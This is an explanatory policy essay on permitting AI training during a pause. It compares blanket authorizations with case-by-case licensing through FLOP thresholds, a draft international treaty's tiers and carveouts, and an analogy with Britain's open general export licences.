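# General authorizations and case-by-case licensing of AI training during a pause

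## Two ways to permit AI training during a pause

A pause on frontier AI training is a binding halt on training AI models above a set limit, with some training below or outside the limit still permitted. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A government can decide which training to permit in two ways. It can publish conditions and let every developer who meets them go ahead, or it can ask each developer to apply and judge the applications one at a time. Governments have long used both methods to control exports of sensitive goods, and much of what can be said about how they would work for AI training is by analogy with export controls.

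Some companies voluntarily slowed training in 2026. OpenAI held up the training of its most powerful models in September, and Anthropic has put off the first training of its next model until at least January 2027 (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). No government had imposed a binding pause by early December 2026, when Lifland (2026) was still arguing for one in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

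### What would stop and what would go on

A training run is a computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The term "training run" covers a model's first training and every later adjustment.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. Developers pass billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training is any training after that. It includes fine-tuning on a chosen set of examples, such as radiological images, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. Running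 a finished model to answer a question, called inference, is not training because it doesn't adjust the model's parameters.

A pause would first target the pre-training of new frontier models. It would stop training rather than use for largely practical reasons. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Large training sites are few and fairly easy to find, whereas a small cluster running a copied model could be almost anywhere. Once a dangerous model exists, a state may also have no way to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy.

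Existing AI products would therefore probably stay in service, and some training would continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that sorts training runs by size, would leave small runs alone and explicitly exempt application-specific systems such as self-driving cars. Barnett likewise expects a workable regime to permit runs with small budgets or narrow, safe aims. Many scientific models would seem to qualify, such as the chemistry language models in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026).

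It is harder to decide which kind of permission fine-tuning should require. Most fine-tuning uses little compute and adapts an existing model to ordinary tasks. But it starts from a model that is already capable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use. A pause that exempted all post-training would let developers keep advancing frontier capabilities.

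Safety research raises a similar difficulty. Researchers sometimes have to train models to study how models misbehave, and a good purpose does not limit what the resulting model can do. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next generation, and it exempts safety and security research. This is some sign of how rule-makers might lean, but the exemption covers the use of a finished model, so it gives little guidance on which new models a safety team should be free to train.

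### Measuring a training run

Limits on AI training are usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of operations it uses, and a compute threshold is the number of FLOP at which a rule begins to apply.

Developers rarely need to count the steps directly. For a dense language model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the standard estimate is

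training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 comes from the two passes that the computer makes for each token. On the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, each parameter costs about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much. Two plus four makes six. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) traces the convention to studies of model scaling from 2020 and 2022.

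The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI include a worked example, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) = 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

*mSFT* (2026) applies the same method to each training stage of OLMo 2, an open model whose largest version has 32 billion parameters. Pre-training on 6.06 trillion tokens took 1.16 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an intermediate phase took 1.04 × 10²³, and all post-training together took 4.07 × 10²¹, or 0.32 percent of the total. A limit on the size of a single run would have to be far lower to restrict such a model's post-training than to restrict its pre-training. This proportion comes from one open model, though, and a developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning may use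 a much larger share of its compute for post-training.

The estimate is also imprecise. According to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), the true multiplier typically lies between 5 and 8, which puts the pre-training of OLMo 2 between 9.7 × 10²³ and 1.55 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That range includes the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training.

Other counting choices change the compute total further. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) multiplies by only the activated parameters. If a model activates a tenth of its parameters, counting all of them would make the run look ten times as large. In reinforcement learning, the model generates trial answers before learning from them, and a counting rule must specify whether to include the compute used to generate them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining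 to Post-Training* includes it. If a regulator published a threshold without a counting rule, each developer could pick the convention that suited it.

### Standing permission or individual license

A general authorization is a standing permission for every activity that meets published conditions, without a separate decision on each one. An individual license permits one named activity, and an official grants it after reviewing an application.

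If a pause came with a general authorization for language models below 10²³ FLOP, the developer of the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter model would calculate its training compute, keep a record of the calculation and start the same day. Under individual licensing, the developer would describe the data, training method, site security and purpose of the model, then wait for a decision. The official could ask questions, refuse, or approve with conditions, such as a round of tests halfway through the run.

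A general authorization takes the regulator almost no work per run, and companies can plan around it, but it permits any run that fits its wording. EU law contains wording that could serve as a model, though there it determines which models carry legal duties, and nobody needs permission to train. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model specialised for a task such as transcription, weather forecasting or gaming is excluded even if its training exceeded that threshold. Anyone with the figures can check the amount of compute, but deciding whether a model is "specialised" takes judgment, and under a general authorization the developer makes that judgment, at least at first.

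Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The indicative test, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For OLMo 2, a third would be about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and post-training used roughly one hundredth of that. If a pause used this threshold to decide which fine-tuning needs a license, practically all post-training like OLMo 2's would proceed without review.

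Class rules also become outdated, because a compute threshold that is cautious when set becomes permissive as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that these improvements cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in two years with about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

Individual review can deal with some of this, since an official can tell a weather model from a general-purpose system that writes software, even if their training runs are the same size. But every application takes up the time of people who understand frontier training, and there are not many of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to contribute to frontier research, and a regulator would have to hire from the same pool as the companies it supervises.

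Under either method the regulator can make two kinds of error. It can permit a run that produces a dangerous model, or it can block or delay a run that would have been harmless. A simple sketch shows how the choice of method trades one against the other. Suppose that a share *p* of the runs in some class is dangerous and that each dangerous run, if it goes ahead, causes harm *H*. A general authorization then costs *pH* per run on average. Under individual review, suppose that officials catch a dangerous run with probability *q*, that each review costs *c*, and that a harmless run loses *d* on average through waiting or mistaken refusal. The cost per run is now (1 − *q*)*pH* + (1 − *p*)*d* + *c*, so review is the better method when

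*q* × *p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *d* + *c*

If, for illustration, one run in a thousand is dangerous and officials catch half of those, review is worthwhile only if the harm from a dangerous run exceeds about 2,000 times the combined cost of reviewing and delaying a run. Harm that large seems unlikely for a small chemistry model, but it is easy to believe for a run near the frontier if one accepts even a modest chance of catastrophe.

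Much depends on *q*, the officials' ability to recognise a dangerous run from its application. If they have almost none, individual review delays training and provides very little protection. If the possible harm is also very large, neither way of permitting training looks good, which leaves prohibition. Scher and colleagues reason in a similar way. They argue that the field has no reliable method for predicting when dangerous capabilities will appear, so governments should set conservative limits and accept the loss of some useful models.

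Their position rests on a wrongful refusal being easier to reverse than a wrongful approval. An official who wrongly refuses a run can approve it next year, but no one can dependably recall a model once copies have spread. This is persuasive for a single run but less so for a whole regime, because the losses from delay add up across every medical or scientific project in the queue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the benefits of such work as one reason for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable", though as Anthropic's chief executive he has an obvious commercial interest in the answer. Delay also carries a political risk. Barnett counts the influence of AI companies among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI at all, and a regulator that held up thousands of harmless runs would presumably give those companies their best argument against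 restraint.

### Why export control, and where the analogy is weak

Export control law requires permission to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad, typically because they have military as well as civilian uses. It is a useful source of cases because officials run general authorizations and individual licenses side by side, sometimes for the same product going to different buyers. The rules often depend on technical parameters, as rules based on compute thresholds would. Export control also shows how companies with a lot of money at stake behave after years of learning what the wording lets them do, which is hard to predict from first principles.

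The analogy to export licensing is weakest when an official has to judge danger. An export license covers something that already exists, so an engineer can measure a machine tool or test an encryption program before it leaves the country. Much of the remaining doubt is about who will receive it and what they will do with it. A training run has no recipient, and it produces a model whose abilities nobody knows beforehand, even if the developer can state the exact number of parameters and training tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and even tests on a finished model do not reliably predict how it will perform in real use.

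Forecasting may improve. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) notes that a model's average error can fall smoothly during training while a particular ability appears abruptly, and it reports some success in predicting when this happens across 466 training runs. However, those runs used small experimental systems, and calibration fitted under one set of training conditions did not carry over to another. The results fall well short of showing that an official could judge a frontier run from a written application.

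A model's ability also changes after training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes improvements that come from outside pre-training and standard post-training and cost very little compared with pre-training. Users find some of them only after release. An exporter's customer can also modify a machine, but an export license reviewer at least starts with a known machine.

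A training regulator would have one advantage over an export official, who can do little once goods have shipped. A large pre-training run stays in a known data center for weeks or months, so the regulator could still intervene after it starts. A license could require the developer to stop at set points and test the partly trained model, so that the reviewer has an actual model to examine. These tests would offer less protection if they were further apart, since an ability that emerges abruptly could appear between two of them.

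## A draft treaty that sorts training runs by size

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow some training runs under a standing permission, require individual approval for others and ban the rest, depending on their size. Scher and colleagues belong to the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, and they propose that the United States and China lead the coalition enforcing the rules. They accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and they describe their numbers as guesses. But they wrote out full clauses, so readers can check how such a system would operate and where it would run into trouble.

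Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two texts set the same compute limits and share much of their wording. They differ mainly in who approves a run and in what happens when nobody answers an application.

### The limits and the reasons for them

Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³. Runs between 10²² FLOP and those ceilings need approval before they start. Below 10²² FLOP, a developer can train a model without reporting it, although separate restrictions on AI research still apply.

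The European Commission's example model would therefore need approval. OLMo 2's pre-training would be just large enough to be banned, but its post-training would need no permission. By the standard formula, a developer could fine-tune a model of OLMo 2's size (32 billion parameters) on about 52 billion tokens before reaching 10²² FLOP, which leaves a lot of room for improving existing models.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' capabilities directly, but they use training compute as a proxy. They set the ban's threshold slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They did not expect models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and the algorithms of the time to be dangerous, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United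 States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a cap below what countries already have.

The lower limit on post-training is for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from running downloaded copies, but according to the draft, they can probably prevent large modifications. The draft also counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, so that a developer can't resume pre-training an old model and claim the higher limit.

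The 10²² FLOP line is based on what a small cluster can compute. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, assuming fairly optimistic speeds. The draft allows clusters of up to that size outside monitored sites. Their owners could do small runs freely but would find a prohibited run impractically slow. Hobbyists would be unlikely to cross the line by accident, and the authors consider models trained at this scale to have been harmless so far. The 10²² line is the best grounded of the three because anyone can check the arithmetic, whereas the ban at 10²⁴ relies much more on the authors' expectations about danger.

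The draft also specifies how to count a training run's operations. Chips can perform more operations per second with less precise numbers, so a developer might try to make a run look smaller by converting low-precision operations into fewer standard ones. Under the draft, the total is the number of operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. The draft does not specify whether the trial answers a model generates during reinforcement learning count toward the total.

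### How a run gets approved

A company that wanted to train a 10²³ FLOP model would go to its own government, which would apply to the treaty's technical body by submitting the plan for the run, all the training code and an estimate of the compute. In Scher and colleagues' version, the government must also submit all the training data. The body's staff would examine the data under supervision and could refuse the run if they got too little access. They would also agree in advance on small changes that the developer may make during training, a sort of general authorization inside an individual license. Otherwise, a developer might have to stop an expensive run to ask about a minor adjustment.

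Inspectors representing the United States and China must be at the training site and must each approve the run in writing before it starts. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. The draft doesn't list acceptable reasons for refusal, so a Chinese inspector could hold up an American company's drug-discovery model for commercial reasons, and an American inspector could do the same in China. Fear of retaliation might restrain both, but it could also lead them to approve each other's runs without enough scrutiny.

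Inspectors must also check that the code uses only techniques on the technical body's whitelist. The whitelist makes it harder to use mid-sized runs to develop more efficient training methods, and an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that someone had done prohibited research. Comparing code with a list is also much easier than predicting what a model will be able to do. However, an approved method can still produce a harmful model if the training data are dangerous, and a harmless new method is prohibited above 10²² FLOP until the technical body adds it.

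*Article IV* of the website version has no whitelist and gives the decision to an international agency. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, its silence counts as approval. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, although a government may appeal against excessive delay.

The 30-day rule protects developers from having their applications ignored, but it hardly protects them from delay, since the agency can extend the deadline with a short notice. An agency with too many applications could let some through unread, so it would catch no dangerous runs among them and the developers would still have lost a month. It could also send extension notices routinely, which would make the deadline mean very little. Under Scher and colleagues' rule, an unanswered application stays unapproved, so a backlog delays training rather than letting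 it proceed unchecked. That fits better with their view that wrongful approval is the worse error, but the amount of delay depends heavily on how many runs fall between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

Review continues after a run starts. In both versions, officials can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and can pause one run or a whole class of runs if they see "worrisome" capabilities or behavior. The agency in the website draft keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation, whereas the technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft passes everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. Sharing the information helps each government verify what the other is doing, but it would give companies good reason to worry about their trade secrets.

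### Exceptions for safer activities

Paragraph 4 of Article IV allows carveouts, or exceptions, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carveout can permit supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which are otherwise banned. It can also give runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP a presumption of approval, which means that the reviewer approves the run unless there is a reason to refuse. The draft also applies a presumption of approval to chip sales between members and a presumption of denial to sales to outsiders.

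In Scher and colleagues' version, the technical body grants carveouts for activities that its head, the Director-General, considers safe, but any member of the Executive Council can veto them. The council's initial members are the United States and China. In the website's version, the Director-General must also consider the activity safe, but a carveout needs a two-thirds vote (ten votes if every member votes) of a 15-member council that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A routine medical carveout would probably be easier to get from the smaller council, because it takes effect unless a member vetoes it. The larger council would be the easier route for a carveout that mainly helped one country's leading AI company, since no single rival could block it.

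The presumption of approval does not fit well into Scher and colleagues' version. Their paragraph 4 describes it as a presumption "from the CTB", the Coalition Technical Body, but the American and Chinese inspectors approve individual runs, and nothing in the article obliges the inspectors to follow the presumption. The website has nearly the same sentence, which works there because the same agency would apply the presumption and make the decision.

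The whitelist creates a similar problem. It applies to every run above 10²² FLOP, and paragraph 4 provides no exemption from it. A safety team that needed to test an experimental training method on a large model, perhaps to learn whether the method makes models deceptive, could get a carveout for the size of its run and still be barred from using the method. The drafters could fix both problems with a sentence or two, but under the current text a company with a carveout could not be sure what it was allowed to do.

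### What the drafts leave open

The carveouts are defined by subject, which is a poor way to define a class of training runs. "Medical technology" could mean a small program that reads X-rays or a large general model trained partly on medical journals. Scher and colleagues offer a better test in Article VIII, which permits research on specific applications if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. But that test applies to research, and an official applying it to a training run would often have to wait until the model was trained and then test it. The draft leaves many other definitions to annexes that governments would write later.

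It is also unclear who would check that a run belongs to its class. Inspectors would read the code for a run that needs approval. For a run above the ban threshold, a carveout requires only "oversight" by the technical body, without specifying who compares the run with the carveout's terms or when. Below 10²² FLOP, the developer estimates its own compute and nobody reviews the estimate. The drafts also do not specify when several runs count as one, so a developer might split its training into smaller runs to stay under a limit.

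An honest miscalculation could have severe consequences. Suppose a university lab plans a run of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP using the standard multiplier of 6. If the true multiplier is 8, which is at the top of the usual range, the run uses 1.2 × 10²² FLOP and requires approval that the lab never sought. A government that discovers the run must stop it and report it. Under Article II, officials must assume that unauthorized development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence. The accused government gets five days to explain, which should clear up an innocent case. If the Executive Council still finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include military strikes as a last resort. Article IV has no lighter procedure for a lab that reports its own miscalculation, so the lab would have a strong reason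 to keep quiet.

An official may also approve a run that turns out to be dangerous. The pause order helps while training continues. Once training ends, the technical body can test the model and use the results to revise the thresholds, but Article IV has no procedure for withdrawing or deleting a model whose training was properly approved. This gap is surprising because the case for low limits depends heavily on mistaken approvals being hard to reverse.

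Neither version covers wrongful refusals in much detail. The right of appeal in the website's Article IV covers delay but does not mention refusal. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a government could use the general dispute procedure, but the council that hears the dispute acts by consensus, so the United States could block any remedy if American inspectors had refused the run.

### The limits in other proposals

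Several other writers have proposed bans on large training runs, usually with much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify compute thresholds. One of the four is by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

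| Proposal | Review begins (FLOP) | Ban begins (FLOP) | Post-training | Computing speed of a cluster (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ | Ban above 10²³ FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10²⁵ | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | License for changes that increase capability | License above 10¹⁷, ban above 10¹⁹ |
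| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | No figure | License above 10¹⁸, ban above 10²⁰ |

The highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. Everything that Scher and colleagues would review, and some of what they would ban, is below the size at which Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would start to require licenses. A run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, would be illegal under Scher and colleagues' treaty but would need no license for its size under the other two proposals. The choice of threshold therefore affects far more runs than the choice between a 30-day deadline and a written signature.

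Koopmanschap and Barten describe the middle tier in Scher and colleagues' draft as monitoring and the equivalent tiers in the other two proposals as licensing. This understates how strict the draft is, since its middle tier also requires permission. Miotti and colleagues' rule for post-training depends on whether a change makes the model more capable, rather than on how much compute it uses. The rule could therefore cover a modification that uses too little compute to reach any compute limit, but someone would have to measure the change in capability.

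### Is 10²⁴ too low?

People already use models that exceed the limit. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10²⁴, and anyone can download them. A critic could reasonably argue that these models have not caused a catastrophe, so a ban on building more of the same size would give up useful products for little extra safety.

Scher and colleagues accept that loss because nobody can tell in advance how much compute produces a dangerous model. They also want to stop before a dangerous model exists, because once one does, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

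Their strongest argument is that a treaty would take years to negotiate, and by then a limit that looks very strict beside the models of 2025 might well be too permissive. They cite a 2024 estimate that algorithmic progress brings a threefold gain each year, the low end of Barnett's range. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in August 2025, used about three times the proposed limit, a gap that about one year of progress would close. If the trend held, a developer in August 2026 could match DeepSeek-V3 without breaking the ban.

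A low limit is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most data centers with around 10,000 H100s, mainly by satellite, if the owners weren't hiding them. Below that size, they conclude, detection gets much harder. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 12 days. A 10²⁷ FLOP run would take 10,000 H100s more than three years, so anyone breaking the higher bans would need a site large enough to notice. The satellite estimate comes from a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues would also use sales records, whistleblowers and inspections, though they say finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

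This is a serious practical objection, but it does not show that larger runs are safe. If a 10²⁵ FLOP model could cause a catastrophe, a ban starting at 10²⁷ would be easy to enforce but would not prevent one. The lower threshold makes sense to someone who accepts the paper's estimate of the danger and expects governments to search thoroughly for hidden chips. Someone who doubts either point has good reason to prefer a higher threshold.

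### A fixed number while algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress also weakens the lower limit. At a threefold gain each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model with 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. A model that the treaty now bans would then need no approval. At the highest rate Barnett cites, a sixtyfold gain each year, this hundredfold reduction would take less than 14 months.

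Officials could lower the limits to keep up, but they would soon be regulating very small projects. If training efficiency tripled each year, the 10²² FLOP line would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁰ after three years to exempt the same level of capability. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in six and a half hours. The regulator would have to choose between reviewing many more runs and letting unreviewed models become more capable.

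For this reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research into more efficient training as well as training itself. They worry about sudden jumps as much as steady progress. They cite one estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, agrees that a cap on compute would not by itself pause AI development, since better data and algorithms would keep producing better models. But a research ban would be much harder to verify than a compute limit, because a few people with ordinary computers can sometimes make progress on algorithms.

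The middle tier would help officials track any remaining progress. The technical body could test models from declared runs to measure how much capability developers were getting from a given amount of compute. If delay posed a security risk, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately for 30 days. Extending the change would require agreement from both the United States and China under Scher and colleagues' rules, or a majority of the 15-member council under the website's rules. The two-country council makes the limits difficult to weaken under commercial pressure, but also difficult to tighten. A government that thought its companies would lose more from a lower threshold could let the temporary change expire.

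Governments might eventually want to raise the limits too. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could do so after years of demonstrated success in making AI systems safe and wide expert agreement that the methods work. Finke points out that companies would work hard to meet any such condition, whatever its purpose. He recommends that the agreement run for a fixed period first, while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing it.

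## Britain's open general export licences

Under the draft treaty, a developer could train a model below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Britain's standing permissions for exports carry more conditions. An open general export licence (OGEL) lets any company send listed goods to listed countries without seeking approval for each sale, if it registers, keeps records and lets inspectors read them. Britain had 72 OGELs and other general licences in force in 2025, covering exports as different as chemicals and vintage aircraft, according to the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026).

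### From registration to audit

The Export Control Joint Unit, the government office that licenses British exports, designs open general export licences (OGELs) for low-risk destinations or less sensitive goods. Exporters can't negotiate the terms. An exporter works out which entry on the control list covers its product, finds an OGEL that permits the sale and registers online. It can usually start exporting as soon as it registers, according to the Unit's *Open general export licences (OGELs)*. It must then quote its registration number on shipping documents, keep records and report its use of the licence each year.

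The annual report contains fairly little detail. *Open Licence Returns*, a guide by the trade consultancy Strong & Herd, describes a form on which exporters state how many times they used the licence for each country and type of end user, such as a government or a company. A shipment of several controlled items counts as one use, so officials learn how often a company exports but little about the goods.

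Inspectors later check whether a company's exports met the terms of the licence. According to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Compliance visits explained* (2018), an inspector normally agrees a date six to eight weeks ahead and sends a questionnaire. On the day, the company provides a list of its exports over at least the past 12 months. The inspector picks a sample without telling the company in advance and compares the papers for each export with the licence. Significant errors lead to a warning letter and usually another visit within six to eight months. If the company fails again on the same licence, it cannot use that licence for three months, and a further failure leads to revocation.

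Exporters who can't meet the terms of an OGEL must apply for an individual licence, which comes in two main forms.

| | Standard individual licence | Open individual licence | Open general licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The applicant | The applicant | Any exporter who meets the terms |
| What it covers | A set quantity of named items for a named recipient | Repeated shipments of named items to named destinations | Listed items to listed destinations |
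| Usual duration | 2 years | 5 years | Until revoked |
| Applications or registrations in 2025 | 14,849 | 444 | 1,192 |

For AI training, a standard individual licence would correspond to permission for one run. An open individual licence would be more like permission for a developer's whole research program. An official would review the plans once, and the developer could then carry out many runs.

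The figures in the table understate the use of OGELs, since one registration can cover any number of shipments for years. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) gives a higher total of 1,590 registrations for 2025, apparently because it includes other types of general licence. It also reports 523 registrations in the first quarter of 2026, well above the quarterly average of 362 since 2008.

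Applicants for a standard individual licence have to wait. The unit aims to finish 70 percent of applications within 20 working days and 99 percent within 60. In the first quarter of 2026, it finished 66 percent within 20 days and 92 percent within 60 on its new computer system, with a median of 16 days. On the old system, which handled far fewer cases, it finished 55 percent within 20 days and 78 percent within 60, with a median of 18 days. Both 20-day figures were better than in 2025, when about half of applications on each system met the target. The actual wait can be longer, because the unit doesn't count time spent waiting for the applicant to supply information. On the new system, the count also restarts if the applicant amends the application.

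In 2025, 19 percent of the outcomes for standard individual licences (2,865 of 15,010) were findings that the exporter did not need a licence. A training regulator could expect similar unnecessary applications if developers were unsure whether a rule covered them, since applying is safer than wrongly assuming they are exempt.

### The 2026 licence for dual-use items

A new open general export licence took effect on 25 June 2026 for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. It merged two earlier general licences and added destinations including South Korea and Chile. The unit expects the change to save exporters more than 500 individual licence applications a year, according to the National Law Review (2026).

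The Export Control Joint Unit's *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026) is only eight pages long. It covers most of the dual-use control list and names the permitted destinations, including the EU countries, the United States and Japan. It excludes further items for particular destinations. Certain imaging cameras, for example, are excluded for South Korea but not for Japan.

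The licence also excludes exports that might contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, missiles that could deliver them, or certain military uses. Exporters can't use it if the government has told them of such a risk or they already know of one. If they only have grounds to suspect one, they must make all reasonable enquiries and be satisfied that the goods are safe to send. They also can't ship goods to a permitted country if they know the goods will go on, unprocessed, to a country outside the list, unless another licence would allow the whole journey.

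A company must register before first using the licence and give an address where officials can inspect its records. It must keep them for at least four years from the end of the calendar year of the export. For physical goods, it must put its licence reference on the customs declaration. It must return the pre-audit questionnaire on time and make any corrections that a warning letter requires. Some sensitive exports to five countries, including Singapore and Chile, also need a separate notification.

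The government can suspend, change or revoke the permission at any time. It may suspend a company from using the OGEL during a criminal investigation, without waiting for a conviction. A suspended company can still apply for individual licences, so it can go on trading if officials approve each application.

Large institutions can handle these duties centrally. The University of Manchester told staff in July that it had registered and that they should stop using two old reference numbers (*New export licence reference for controlled exports*, 2026). At Imperial College London, researchers fill in a form about their exports and a central office keeps the records (*Reporting and record keeping*). Universities that train many small models could probably do much the same under a pause.

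### What inspectors find

The unit carried out 383 compliance checks in 2025, up from 270 in 2024, according to the UK Government. It sent 66 warning letters and suspended two exporters' licences for repeated breaches. Inspectors rated 64 of the 362 checks with published results (about 18 percent) non-compliant, a category for significant errors such as sending goods to a country that the licence does not permit. They rated another 66 "not fully compliant", usually because of repeated administrative mistakes or a substantive error in one shipment among several.

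Companies did worst on their first inspection, when 19 of 78 were non-compliant. Only five of the 60 revisits to companies that had failed before found non-compliance again. Some companies might have improved anyway, but the difference suggests that inspection and a warning help companies learn the rules.

These results are a poor guide to how often exporters in general break the rules. The unit concentrates on priority sites and follows intelligence, so it may find more problems than a random sample would. But inspectors choose which exports to check from the company's own list, so without information from elsewhere they could easily miss an export that the company left out. The checks also include companies with other types of licence, so the figures do not give a failure rate for OGELs alone.

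### What registration adds to an exemption

A government could exempt low-risk exports, or small training runs, without imposing any other requirement. Three OGELs come close to this because they require no registration. Two are for goods that leave Britain again after an exhibition or demonstration, and the third is for historic military vehicles and artillery pieces. Most OGELs do require registration, so the government evidently thinks it is worth the trouble.

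Because companies register to use a general licence, officials know whom to contact when its rules change. Officials change the rules often. They amended 21 of the 72 general licences in 2025, and in February of that year they removed Rwanda from four licences for military goods. Companies usually don't have to register again after a change. When the Export Control Joint Unit replaced the licence for an international fighter-jet program in September 2026, existing registrations remained valid (*NTE 2026/19*, 2026). A training regulator could use the same approach to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improved.

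A company also accepts inspection as a condition of using the licence. Officials can visit without evidence of an offence, and they can take action if the company cancels a visit at short notice or fails to return its questionnaire. If the exports were simply exempt from licensing, officials might have no record that the company was relying on the exemption, or an agreed place to find its papers.

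The power to suspend one company's licence may be the most useful addition. Under an exemption, a regulator that distrusted one developer might have to prosecute it or narrow the exemption for everyone. British courts convicted nobody of an export-control offence in 2025, but the unit could still send warnings and take away licences. Warning letters would also give a regulator a mild response to honest mistakes, which the draft treaty lacks.

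A list of users doesn't show what they did under their licences. The UK Government says its licensing unit, the Export Control Joint Unit, has long wanted to publish data on how companies use their licences but has not had the data in a usable form. In May 2026 the unit announced in *NTE 2026/13* that it would require licence references on customs declarations for physical exports under all relevant OGELs. That should help with goods but not with software or technical files sent electronically, which don't go through customs. A training run has no customs declaration either, so a regulator would need another independent record, which the data center's operator could supply.

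### When an audit comes too late

An audit can stop a company from repeating a breach, but it can't undo the first one. This may be tolerable if the breach is a missing signature or a low-risk machine sent to the wrong country, but much less so if it results in a dangerous AI model that someone has already copied.

Suppose a developer carries out one prohibited run a year, and each year there is a chance *a* that an inspector examines that year's run and recognises the breach. On average the developer completes 1/*a* prohibited runs before anyone stops it, or five if *a* is 20 percent. Hiring more inspectors reduces the number of repeat breaches, but even if inspectors catch every breach at the end of the year, the developer has already completed one prohibited run.

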